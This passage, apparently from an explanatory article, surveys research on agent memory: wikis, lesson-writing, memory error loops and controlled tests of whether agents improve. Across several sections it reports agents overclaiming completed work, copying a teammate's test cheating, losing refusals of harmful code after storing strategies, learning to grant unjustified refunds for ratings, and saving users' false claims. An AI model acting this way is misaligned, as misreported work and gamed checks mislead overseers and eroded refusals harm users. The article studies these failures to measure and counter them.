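| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki after 2 sessions | 54% |
| Search and wiki after 128 sessions | 61% |

The rise from 13% to 48% is large, but even the finished wiki did worse on its own than an ordinary search. Adding it to an agent that could already search raised the score by eight points, on a small set of questions, and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions had used a million tokens, the agent would have had to answer 6,400 questions with the wiki to save as many tokens as those sessions used. Fewer questions would be enough if the better answers were themselves worth some extra tokens.

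The wiki gave mixed results on legal documents. It helped most on the merger questions, many of which also required judgement or arithmetic, and helped little when a single file contained the answer. In another task, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, so an agent would have done better to read the originals.

Several agents wrote contract terms into a shared table in a wiki and overwrote each other's entries. A briefing based on that wiki included only 41 of the 57 facts that the graders were looking for. Anthropic had Claude examine the failure, propose new instructions and rebuild the wiki. The new instructions gave each contract its own page, written by one agent, and required exact quotations. The next briefing included all 57 facts, according to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*.

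Here Claude changed both the memory's contents and the procedure for building it. But it revised the instructions after seeing what had gone wrong on this task, so the perfect score doesn't show how well those instructions would work on a different set of contracts.

### How rewriting loses detail

Quoting the contracts exactly helped because a model usually drops something when it rewrites a text, and small losses add up. If each rewrite kept a random 95% of the details, about 60% would remain after ten rewrites and 8% after fifty.

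The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a case of "context collapse" on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks across apps. A model rewrote all of its accumulated advice at every step. Once the text had grown large, the model replaced it with a much shorter, less informative summary, and performance dropped sharply. The paper also describes a "brevity bias", in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt produce short, generic advice. This would leave the expense agent with "check invoices carefully" in place of its rule about breakfast.

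The remedy is to make small, itemised edits. The memory becomes a list of separate entries, and the model proposes changes only to the ones that need them:

```
replace 14: "Since May, include breakfast in the hotel total."
add 31:     "The finance portal now accepts spreadsheets."
```

The other entries stay exactly as they were because the model never has to write them out again. The list keeps growing, though, so the agent still has to merge or remove entries eventually. These edits can lose information too, but a bad one damages only a few entries.

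Microsoft's *EvoLib* (2026) draws skills from successful attempts and insights from mistakes, and refines these lessons gradually as new ones arrive. Before saving a new lesson, it looks for similar ones in its library and tries to combine them into a more general one. For example, "hotel bills may include breakfast" and "conference fees may include lunch" might become "check whether any travel bill includes meals".

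EvoLib also weights each lesson by how much it helps with the current task and how much it contributes to useful lessons later on. The note about breakfast could therefore keep a high weight even if the agent no longer used it, because the broader rule came from it. MemRL's usefulness score, by contrast, counts only what happens when the agent retrieves a particular experience.

Microsoft reports that EvoLib beat the leading retrieval-based memories on maths, programming and long decision-making tasks, and that its performance stayed stable when the task order changed. It learns without correct answers or outside feedback, which suits a personal agent whose user rarely grades its work. This becomes a weakness if the agent misjudges its own results. A general rule about meals would also fail on the Geneva trip, and no outside feedback would reveal the error until the client complained.

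### Whether to condense at all

Some developers think agents should leave their history mostly unedited. Kumar, whose company Hatchery sells such a system, reports that letting an agent query its own event log matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks. Stronger models gained more from querying the log, and dreaming gave them nothing they couldn't already find there.

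Kumar argues that an agent searching the log condenses the material only after seeing the question, so it can keep the details relevant to that question. A stronger model does this better, which would explain why it benefits less from notes prepared in advance.

Independent work supports keeping the raw record. In the GrepMem experiments by Yang et al., a searchable log beat a summary-based method by 8.8 percentage points on research sessions with several questions. However, their agent also had summaries and used the log to recover what those left out. He et al. likewise found that plain retrieval usually beat more elaborate memories.

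But these benchmarks mostly test recall, where the agent has to find an answer that is somewhere in the history. The expense agent also needs to notice patterns, such as three rejected reports having the same cause. It could work these out from the log each time, but it would have to repeat the work for every report, and it would first have to suspect that a pattern existed.

Anthropic's results are the best evidence on the other side. Even Opus 5, a strong model, did better with a wiki and search than with search alone, and it used fewer tokens per question. The improvement on the merger questions suggests that condensing is most useful when an answer depends on connections between documents. Anthropic sells dreaming, so it has a commercial interest too. Its wikis also came from company files and contracts, not from an agent's record of its own work, so the results don't directly contradict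 Hatchery's finding.

On software projects, theahura found no benefit from letting agents search old transcripts, and little benefit from automatically mining those transcripts for better context unless a person was involved.

The two designs overlap. Kumar also proposes prepared views of the history, provided that the log underneath never changes, and Anthropic's dreaming needed the log to correct the note about Mt. Moon. A fair comparison would give the same model the same recurring tasks with a log, with notes and with both, and would count the tokens spent on dreaming. In the meantime, a personal agent can keep both, because the text of 2,000 tasks at 5,000 tokens each takes up only about 40 megabytes. An agent that deletes this text after summarizing it can't check the summary against it later.

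## How wrong lessons enter memory and spread

An agent that keeps its log can check its notes against what happened, but the log often doesn't show whether the work was good. The Lyon report ended with the word ACCEPTED, which is unusually clear feedback. More often, an agent sends an email, books a hotel or tidies a folder, and nobody tells it whether it did well. It still has to decide which methods to save, and if it chooses wrongly, it will find a bad lesson in its memory in later sessions.

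### How an agent decides that a method worked

| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses in personal work |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Errors that someone thought to test for | Nearly everything, because few chores come with tests |
| Result in the environment | A form that didn't go through, a booking that doesn't exist | A wrong figure that the form accepts |
| The user's correction | Broken private rules and matters of taste | Errors the user doesn't notice or mention |
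| Another model's verdict | Obvious failures | Failures that end with a confident message |
| The agent's own opinion | Failures the agent noticed | Failures that come from its own misunderstanding |

Tests are usually the best evidence, but they can reject good work or pass bad work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the test had rejected a valid solution. An agent that learned from those wrong verdicts would write lessons against methods that worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case of the opposite error, in which a coding agent reported that all its tasks were complete after two tests had passed, although its code skipped a required step for some database tables.

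When an agent has no tests to run, it can still look at the result, which is safer than trusting its own closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes customer-service agents that claimed to have processed a refund when the database had no record of one. Such false claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently.

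An agent can reach a correct result by a bad method. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counted a success only if the agent had also followed the required procedure. On retail tasks, this lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58% and a Mistral model's from 68% to 16%. If the expense agent guessed a missing amount and finance accepted the report, the agent might save guessing as a method.

Only a person can supply a private rule like the one about breakfast. *I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn* (Jozefiak, 2026) credits a personal agent's progress mainly to short corrections, such as a request for plain text, which the agent saves for later sessions. The article describes one user's experience and includes no comparison. Silence is harder for an agent to learn from, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied or may not have looked.

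Even an explicit rating depends on when the agent asks for it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) includes runs in which simulated users told the agent not to send something they had originally asked it to submit. When the agent finished, 62% of these users judged the task done, but only 7% did after they saw that the website hadn't changed and reread the original request. Neither rating is simply correct, because the users had changed their instructions.

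Developers often use a language model as the judge instead. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with experts' labels on web tasks. About 30% of the runs that even the best judge accepted were failures. Hand-written rules were more often right when they accepted a run, but recognised only 56% of the real successes. Advani found that judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. The judges in both studies were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

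An agent's opinion of its own work is even easier to obtain. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), three models graded their own answers to factual questions and approved between 31% and 54% of the wrong ones. A stronger judge helped little because it tended to be wrong about the same answers. A checker that looked up outside evidence did much better. Its scores correlated with the truth at 0.76, compared with 0.29 for the largest model that judged without looking anything up.

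Newer agents also give misleading accounts of what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files in its report. A model that writes lessons should therefore read the tool results in the trajectory and not rely on the final report.

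Letta tested how much an agent's lessons improve when they are based on better evidence. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A model reviewed each run, and the agent turned the review into a skill. When the reviewer saw only the records of the runs, the agent's score with the resulting skills rose by 9 percentage points, its costs fell by 15.7% and it made 10.4% fewer tool calls. When the reviewer also saw the output of the human-written tests, the score rose by 15.7 percentage points.

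The model's own review produced more than half of the gain. But the agent used the skills on the same tasks they came from, and test output can reveal what a test checks. Some of the extra gain may therefore reflect knowledge of those tests rather than skills that would help on new tasks. The expense agent's closest equivalent to test output is a rejection message that gives a reason, which it gets only when finance checks the report.

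### Why hard tasks fill memory with failures

A judge's error rate alone doesn't show how many of the saved methods are bad. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, then the share of stored "successes" that are really failures is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, it accepts 45 successes and 10 failures, so 18% of the stored "successes" are failures. If only 20 succeed, it accepts 18 successes and 16 failures, and the share of failures rises to 47%. The share rises because there are more failures for the judge to accept, even though its error rates are the same. An agent's memory is therefore least reliable for the tasks it fails most often, where it most needs help.

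Later rounds can make this worse. Agents tend to follow stored examples, so bad ones cause more failures, and the same judge then accepts some of the failed attempts. Asadolahi and colleagues model this loop and estimate its strength on BIRD, a test of writing database queries. The agent's failure rate on BIRD rose by about 0.38 percentage points for every one-point rise in the share of its trusted memories that were wrong. The table applies that figure to the judge above, assuming for simplicity that each round's accepted attempts replace the previous memory.

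| Share of stored "successes" that are failures | Half of attempts succeed without memory | A fifth succeed without memory |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 18% | 47% |
| After round 2 | 23% | 91% |
| In the long run | 24% | 100% |

The 100% comes from extending a straight line well beyond the data, so it isn't a forecast. The difference between the columns is more informative. Errors settle at a somewhat higher level when tasks are moderately hard, but can come to make up most of the memory when tasks are very hard.

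On BIRD, the agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory and 54.0% with a memory it had graded itself. When a separate check flagged doubtful memories and the harness lowered their scores, accuracy rose to 56.9%. Self-graded memory therefore added 1.6 points, but its errors lost at least 2.9.

### How one bad lesson leads to more failures

*Hippo* (2026) describes a bad lesson drawn from a single success. An agent had to list the code repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. In three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A", although suitable repositories existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

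A later version hid the answer from the model that wrote the lessons and excluded lucky successes. The lesson it produced was to sort the repositories by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Both changes happened together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

Bad memories can also lead an agent to write more bad memories. *RoMeRL* (2026) replaced a tenth of an agent's initial memories with versions that kept their titles but contained no usable advice. When an agent using MemRL, which scores memories by usefulness, retrieved one of these, it wrote another that was just as empty. RoMeRL's own method, which replaces weak memories with better ones, removed most of the empty memories within three rounds.

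A false belief may last because the agent stops doing anything that could disprove it. In a block-building world described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's notes contained the belief that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. The agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group. After the researchers erased the belief from its notes, it built taller towers.

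An agent can draw the wrong lesson even when it judges the outcome correctly, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests this with 256 invented recurring tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, the better tool failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool.

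In the new sessions, the 11 models chose the worse tool an average of 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, showed little or no effect. Under ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs, the model has to write recovery procedures, which may lead it to recommend a change even when none is needed.

Two changes to the instructions helped. Telling the model to judge a decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the figure to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, and letting the model write that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. A personal agent could adopt either change without new software.

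### Testing a skill before saving it

A useful change to a skill can break something that used to work. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search skill that removes duplicate results before ranking the rest. An edit adds a better ranking method but drops the removal step. Most answers stay the same, so a test that checks only the final answer can miss the problem.

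Their system attaches a set of tests to each skill, based on its past successes and failures. Some tests check answers, others check that the agent took a required step or avoided a known mistake. When a model proposes an edit, the harness runs the tests and then does one of three things:

- If every test passes, it saves the new version.
- If the failures look repairable, it sends them back to the model for a limited number of further attempts.
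- If the failures are severe or the repairs don't work, it keeps the old version.

Checking skill edits against fixed tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points across three benchmarks and four methods of editing skills. It lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points and added about 14% to the cost. The model can't change the tests to fit an edit while repairing it. Of the versions that passed the fixed tests, 9% had broken something, compared with 24% when a model wrote the tests after seeing the edit.

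The expense agent could keep the Lyon invoice as a test. Any new version of its hotel function would have to split the €412 total into €376 for the hotel and €36 for breakfast. This would catch a careless edit. But when finance starts including breakfast in the hotel total in May, the test would also block the correct edit until someone removed the test. Yi and colleagues' system can remove such a test when it has the correct answer to compare with, but a personal agent usually doesn't have that answer.

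If the agent wrongly counts a run as a success, a test based on that run will protect the mistake. A new skill has no past runs to test against, so the system saves it unchecked. *Skill-V* (2026) takes a related approach, treating every stored skill as a claim that later evidence can overturn.

An agent can also save a lesson first and then track how it performs. The system in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts how often each lesson precedes a success or a failure, and can remove those with poor records. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, points out that methods like this can let in harmful skills before there is enough evidence against them. For a yearly task such as a tax return, gathering that evidence could take several years.

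### Behaviour that drifts as memory grows

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour in ways that its task scores don't show. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save the strategies it found. They then asked it to write harmful code. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests. With them in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's model was the same throughout. The experiment compared these strategies with no notes, so having a long text about solving coding tasks in the context window may explain part of the drop in refusals.

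In another experiment, an agent handled simulated customer-service requests for 100 rounds, and researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had given a customer an unjustified refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The rating accurately recorded the customer's opinion but did not reflect what the company wanted.

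Shao and colleagues gave seven models invented histories in which a harmful shortcut had worked well. The models took the harmful option in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. This shows that memory can easily mislead a model, but because the researchers wrote the histories to be tempting, the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use.

One simple remedy tested was a prompt telling the agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. With this prompt, the harmful choices fell to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Both results were still far from those without memory.

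Restoring an older version of the memory would be more direct. Letta stores its skills as text files, which the version-control program git can track, so a user can see what changed and undo it. For the customer-service agent, the version from round 50 would be an obvious choice, though Shao and colleagues didn't test this. Someone has to notice the problem first, so it helps to rerun a few fixed test requests regularly. Restoring an old version also discards any good lessons saved since then.

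### When the agent saves a user's mistake

Users can be wrong too, and an agent that agrees too readily may save the error to memory. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this persistent sycophancy in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never right, and the agent records that the user prefers to keep everything. In a later chat, the user asks for a guide to help a client clear a cluttered room, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

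Their benchmark has 1,600 tasks, which they ran with 16 models in both Hermes and OpenClaw. In each task, a simulated user makes a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The harness clears the conversation but keeps any notes the agent wrote. The agent then answers three neutral questions in a new chat, and a judge checks whether the answers rely on the claim.

Agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and in 35.6% where they hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, but comparing runs of the same task still leaves a gap of 28.4 percentage points. The newest models relied on the claim less often, but their rate was still more than twice as high with a saved note (40.8%) as without one (16.8%). *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a different test, also found that existing memory systems often make agents more sycophantic.

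The agents often changed a claim's status as they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it didn't record where the claim came from. For example, if the expense agent's user says, "I don't think finance minds about breakfast any more," the agent might save this:

> Finance accepts breakfast in the hotel total.

A better note would record the source:

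> User's guess on 4 May, not checked with finance: breakfast may now go in the hotel total.

With the better note, a later session has a reason to check. Mao and colleagues found that answers relied on a claim most often when the note had given it extra authority, but they didn't test whether recording the source prevents this. They tested four other remedies with the model MiniMax-M3. The table gives the results for Hermes, and those for OpenClaw were similar.

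| Remedy | Answers relied on the claim, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 36.3% | 33.6% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 36.3% | 27.8% |
| A strong instruction tells the agent not to save the claim | 35.3% | 29.3% |

The first three figures are for follow-up questions on the same subject, and the last covers all tasks. For comparison, the rate was 30.0% when the agent hadn't saved the claim.

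Distrusting every note had the largest effect, but it might also make the agent doubt good notes, such as the original rule about breakfast. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much useful personalisation survived. Asking the agent to fix its notes worked fairly well, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still there after two requests. It is therefore worth opening the file to check that an unwanted note is gone.

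Regular user review could catch many of these errors. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, combining selective saving with deletion raised success by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies. But a real user would be slower than the simulated reviewer in those experiments, and would probably approve some of their own mistaken claims.

### Agents that copy cheating

An agent may also learn that breaking a rule brings success. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to cheat the test could pass. The instructions forbade cheating. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Cheating rates differed greatly between models, and Claude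 Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Withdrawing the approval helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the record still included code that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway.

The study is about teammates rather than an agent's history with one user, but two of its conditions come closer to personal memory. When agents saw the cheat recorded as their own earlier attempt at the same problem, 72 of 84 copied it. When new agents worked on a different problem with only the notes of an agent that had seen a cheat, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of those given notes from an agent that hadn't. So cheating may spread less through notes to new tasks than through raw records to repeats of the same task.

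If the expense agent once got a report accepted by splitting a bill to stay under a spending limit, adding a note that this was wrong might therefore not be enough to roll back the lesson. Keeping the record out of ordinary searches as well would probably be safer, though Vaid didn't test removal.

### Text from outside and private information

A personal agent reads emails, web pages and shared files, and text from any of them can end up in its memory, so someone can plant a false memory there. Recording the source of each note helps the harness tell the user's rule from a sentence in a stranger's email, and the harness can require the user's approval before outside text becomes a lasting instruction. But protection against planted text won't stop ordinary errors. Two models in Nakayashiki's study rarely followed an unexplained order in memory to use the worse tool, but were misled by lessons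 they had written themselves.

Memory is a privacy risk even when it is accurate. The expense agent's records show where the user slept, who paid and which bank account received the money. Anyone who gains access to the memory gets all of this, and the agent may reveal details from one task while doing another.

A saved skill can also expose private data if the agent reuses it in the wrong setting. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which together can identify someone. The researchers suggest scanning new tools for weaknesses and having a model recheck them before each use in a new setting, but didn't test either step.

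Deleting old records reduces the damage from a leak but also removes evidence the agent could use to correct its lessons. The user could set different time limits for different kinds of records. For example, the agent might keep the breakfast rule and the rejection message behind it for as long as the rule applies, but delete the Lyon invoice once the user no longer needs it for tax or accounting.

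## Whether agents measurably improve over time

Checking, correcting and reviewing an agent's memory is worth the effort only if the memory makes the agent better at its user's work. A score that rises over the months does not by itself show this, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to what the agent has stored.

### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose finance accepts 12 of the expense agent's 20 reports at the first attempt in January, and 16 of 20 in June. The user may have taken simpler trips in June, or the provider may have switched the agent to a stronger model. Chance alone could also easily produce a difference of four reports in 20.

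The order of tasks can make an agent appear to improve when it has learned nothing. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of an agent with no memory as it worked through web tasks in their usual order. In two of the three sequences, it completed about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the 150th, because the later tasks are harder. If the same agent had done the tasks in reverse, it would have appeared to roughly double its success rate.

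Epoch AI has models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* several times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started from higher scores. Epoch AI saw no evidence that the newer models learned any better as they played.

Chance can also affect an agent's score. When Ye and colleagues ran the same agent without memory three times on 180 tasks from the GitLab part of WebArena, its best and worst results differed by 4.4 percentage points. Researchers have reported smaller differences as improvements.

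### Running the same tasks with memory off

The remedy is to run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with access to what it stored earlier and once without. The model, prompts, tools and grading stay the same. The persistence gap is the difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{off}}$$

With invented figures for the expense agent, the comparison might look like this:

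| | Early reports | Late reports | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Memory off | 58% | 75% | 17 points |
| Gap | 2 points | 5 points | 3 points |

The agent's score rose by 20 points, but memory accounts for only three of them. The other 17 would have come without it, perhaps because the later reports were easier.

That three-point gap could still be noise. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between them varies with a standard deviation of about 2.8, because both scores contribute noise. Confirming a small gap therefore takes several runs.

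An average gap also doesn't show whether the benefit keeps growing. An agent that learned one useful rule from its first task and nothing afterwards could have the same gap on every later task. To see growth, researchers have to plot a learning curve of the gap against the number of tasks completed, though even a rising curve wouldn't by itself prove recursive self-improvement.

### PAST-Bench

PAST-Bench, from August 2026, applies this control to personal agents. Xue and colleagues wrote 26 scenarios that cover four capabilities and contain 204 episodes, each a single task in a fresh session. The last column averages the gap over seven models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

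| Capability | Scenarios (episodes) | Example | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 5 (41) | Leave outside observers off the list when sharing a note | 0.30 |
| Reusing procedures | 8 (64) | Follow a saved routine for sorting support tickets | 0.10 |
| Looking things up in time | 6 (48) | Check an earlier release decision before answering | 0.08 |
| Updating | 7 (51) | Use the new release date after a correction | 0.26 |

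A typical scenario begins with a cold episode, which measures how the agent behaves before it has anything to remember. Learning episodes then give it a rule, a procedure or a correction. Evaluation episodes require that information without repeating it. For the third capability, the researchers put the information into memory beforehand, so the agent only has to think to look for it.

Control episodes test other explanations for a gain. Some remove the information the agent should have saved, and others add irrelevant details, an obsolete record or the wrong skill. Xue and colleagues count a gap as evidence of improvement only if it exceeds what such shortcuts could explain.

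The first comparison used the Hermes agent with every model. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the scores beside them because of rounding.

| Model | Memory off | Memory on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
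| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Every model did usefully better with memory, but recall of facts improved more (by 0.23 to 0.37) than reuse of procedures (by 0.03 to 0.19). Judging by the logs, this is probably because Hermes often solved a task in a learning session but left the method in the transcript or scattered it over several near-duplicate notes, so the next session had no skill to open.

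Xue and colleagues also checked whether the gains came through memory. They compared each agent's logs with the steps it should have taken, such as saving the right content, retrieving it, replacing outdated facts and keeping irrelevant notes out. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and a lightweight agent called nanobot both had a gap of 0.13, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this check and nanobot 0.57. Nanobot's gain came mostly from updates, and it did slightly worse at reusing procedures with memory on than off.

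This check shows only that the agent's behaviour was consistent with using its memory. Deleting or corrupting one note and watching what changes would give stronger evidence, and Xue and colleagues suggest it as future work. The on/off comparison is more convincing because only access to stored material differs.

The grading is a weaker point. MiniMax-M2.7 graded the open-ended tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and in a check of 48 samples, its score was within 0.25 of the human average only 69% of the time. Some of these errors should cancel out, since the same judge graded both conditions.

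Memory doesn't always help. Agent-Zero, which divides tasks among sub-agents, scored 0.08 lower overall with memory on. Its score fell by 0.27 on recalling facts and 0.13 on updates but rose by 0.11 on procedures. Agent-Zero had four times as long per task as Hermes, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the overall drop.

### Hermes+ and the trouble with gaps

Xue and colleagues then modified Hermes to fix the failures they had found. Their version, Hermes+, makes five changes:

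- It checks memory before planning.
- It saves each fact with its scope and expiry date, and shows the model only the current version.
- It saves procedures as skills and ranks them by relevance.
- It blocks an answer that depends on past work until the agent has read its memory.
- It replaces outdated information at the end of each session.

With MiniMax-M2.7, the average gap rose from 0.13 to 0.15. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.04 for Hermes and 0.06 for Hermes+, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Updates improved most clearly, with the gap doubling from 0.12 to 0.24, but results there also varied more between runs. The score for reusing procedures fell from 0.55 to 0.38.

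Hermes and Hermes+ both scored 0.66 overall with memory on. The gap between the scores with memory on and off grew only because Hermes+ did slightly worse with memory off. With just one of the five changes, the rule that blocks answers until the agent reads its memory, Hermes had the largest gap of any version, 0.17, but scored only 0.55 with memory on. An agent that must consult its memory probably does badly when that memory is empty. The gap is therefore a good test of whether memory matters to an agent, but a poor way to choose between agents. The score with memory on matters more to a user who always leaves memory on.

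With this model, Hermes+ also used about 2.5 times as many tokens per episode as Hermes. Across five models, its gap was larger than Hermes's on two, the same on one and smaller on two.

Some of the changes interfered with each other. In one database migration scenario, Hermes+ checked its skill list in both learning sessions but never saved a new skill. Without the new format for facts, it saved one in the first session and opened it in both evaluation sessions. The more elaborate format for facts may have made it less clear where procedures belonged.

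### More runs and different task orders

Also in August 2026, Ye and colleagues at Salesforce published a much less favourable result. They retested Agent Workflow Memory, which saves workflows, and ReasoningBank, which saves general advice. Most earlier studies of web agents had reported a single run in a single task order. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times and also tried two shuffled orders. They told the model that wrote the lessons whether each task had really succeeded, so mistakes by an AI judge can't explain the result.

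The table shows the percentage of WebArena's 812 tasks that the agent completed with GPT-5-mini. The agent without memory treats every task separately, so the table gives it the same figure for every task order.

| Memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

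In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, with a *p*-value of 0.23. If memory had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time. Three more runs lowered the *p*-value to 0.07, which is suggestive but still above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lost an average of 4.5 points.

The default order runs roughly from easy to hard, probably because the simple tasks were written first. An agent that starts with tasks it can do saves working methods to use on harder ones, while an agent that starts with hard tasks has mostly failures to learn from. Shuffling may also have separated similar tasks that were close together in the original list. A personal agent can't count on either advantage, because its user won't sort requests by difficulty.

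This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for all of Ye and colleagues' results. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks that involve images, ReasoningBank scored 56.0% and 56.4% in the shuffled orders, slightly above its 55.6% in the default order and the 54.9% scored without memory.

Results also tended to vary more from run to run when memory was on. The standard deviation rose in 17 of 24 comparisons (two methods, each on 12 groups of tasks). On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

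One reason is that an accident early in a run can affect the rest of the run. In one task, a map website failed to show a route, so the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance. Its answer happened to be right, and it saved the method. The earlier the method entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it for later tasks.

The evidence that memory itself increases the variation is weaker than it looks from the count of 17 out of 24. With two other models, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in 7 of 12 groups and 5 of 12, about what chance would produce. Each standard deviation is also only a rough estimate, because it comes from three runs. The results do show that a single run can be very misleading, with or without memory.

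Newer agents without memory have also matched some of the results that older agents reached with it. On the WebArena tasks where ReasoningBank had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate to 53.9%, GPT-5-mini completed 55.3% without memory, though it had a better harness.

### Why the lessons went wrong

Ye and colleagues suspected that memory did harm partly because the model that wrote the lessons lacked information about the agent's limits. It recommended APIs that the agent couldn't call. It also recommended asking the user for confirmation, which is sensible in ordinary work, but the test had no user to reply. That advice could leave the agent waiting until it ran out of time.

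Vague requests caused trouble too. One task read, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard on a shopping site, but it gave medical advice and failed. It then saved a lesson about gathering details from patients before advising them, which could only distract it in later shopping tasks.

The researchers then gave the lesson-writing model three kinds of extra information: the criteria for scoring each task, a record of clicks and other actions that had failed, and instructions about which actions the agent couldn't take. Ye and colleagues calculate that together these recovered 31% of the loss in the shuffled orders, but the agent still did worse than with no memory. A personal agent rarely has scoring criteria, but its harness can easily supply the other two.

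Ye and colleagues also found this problem in an agent that reviews each task and edits a folder of memory files, which is closer to how current products work. With this memory, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on a benchmark of office software tasks fell from 24.5% to 22.3%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 30.5% to 29.7%. Those drops are small enough to be noise, but neither model showed any sign of improvement.

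### Puzzles that keep coming back

A stream of varied web tasks may give an agent few chances to reuse what it remembers. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) avoids this problem with a stream of 200 grid puzzles built from 25 recurring rules. Each rule appears eight times and goes unused for about 30 puzzles between periods of use. Demonstrations and wrong answers use up a budget, so an agent that uses less of it has learned more.

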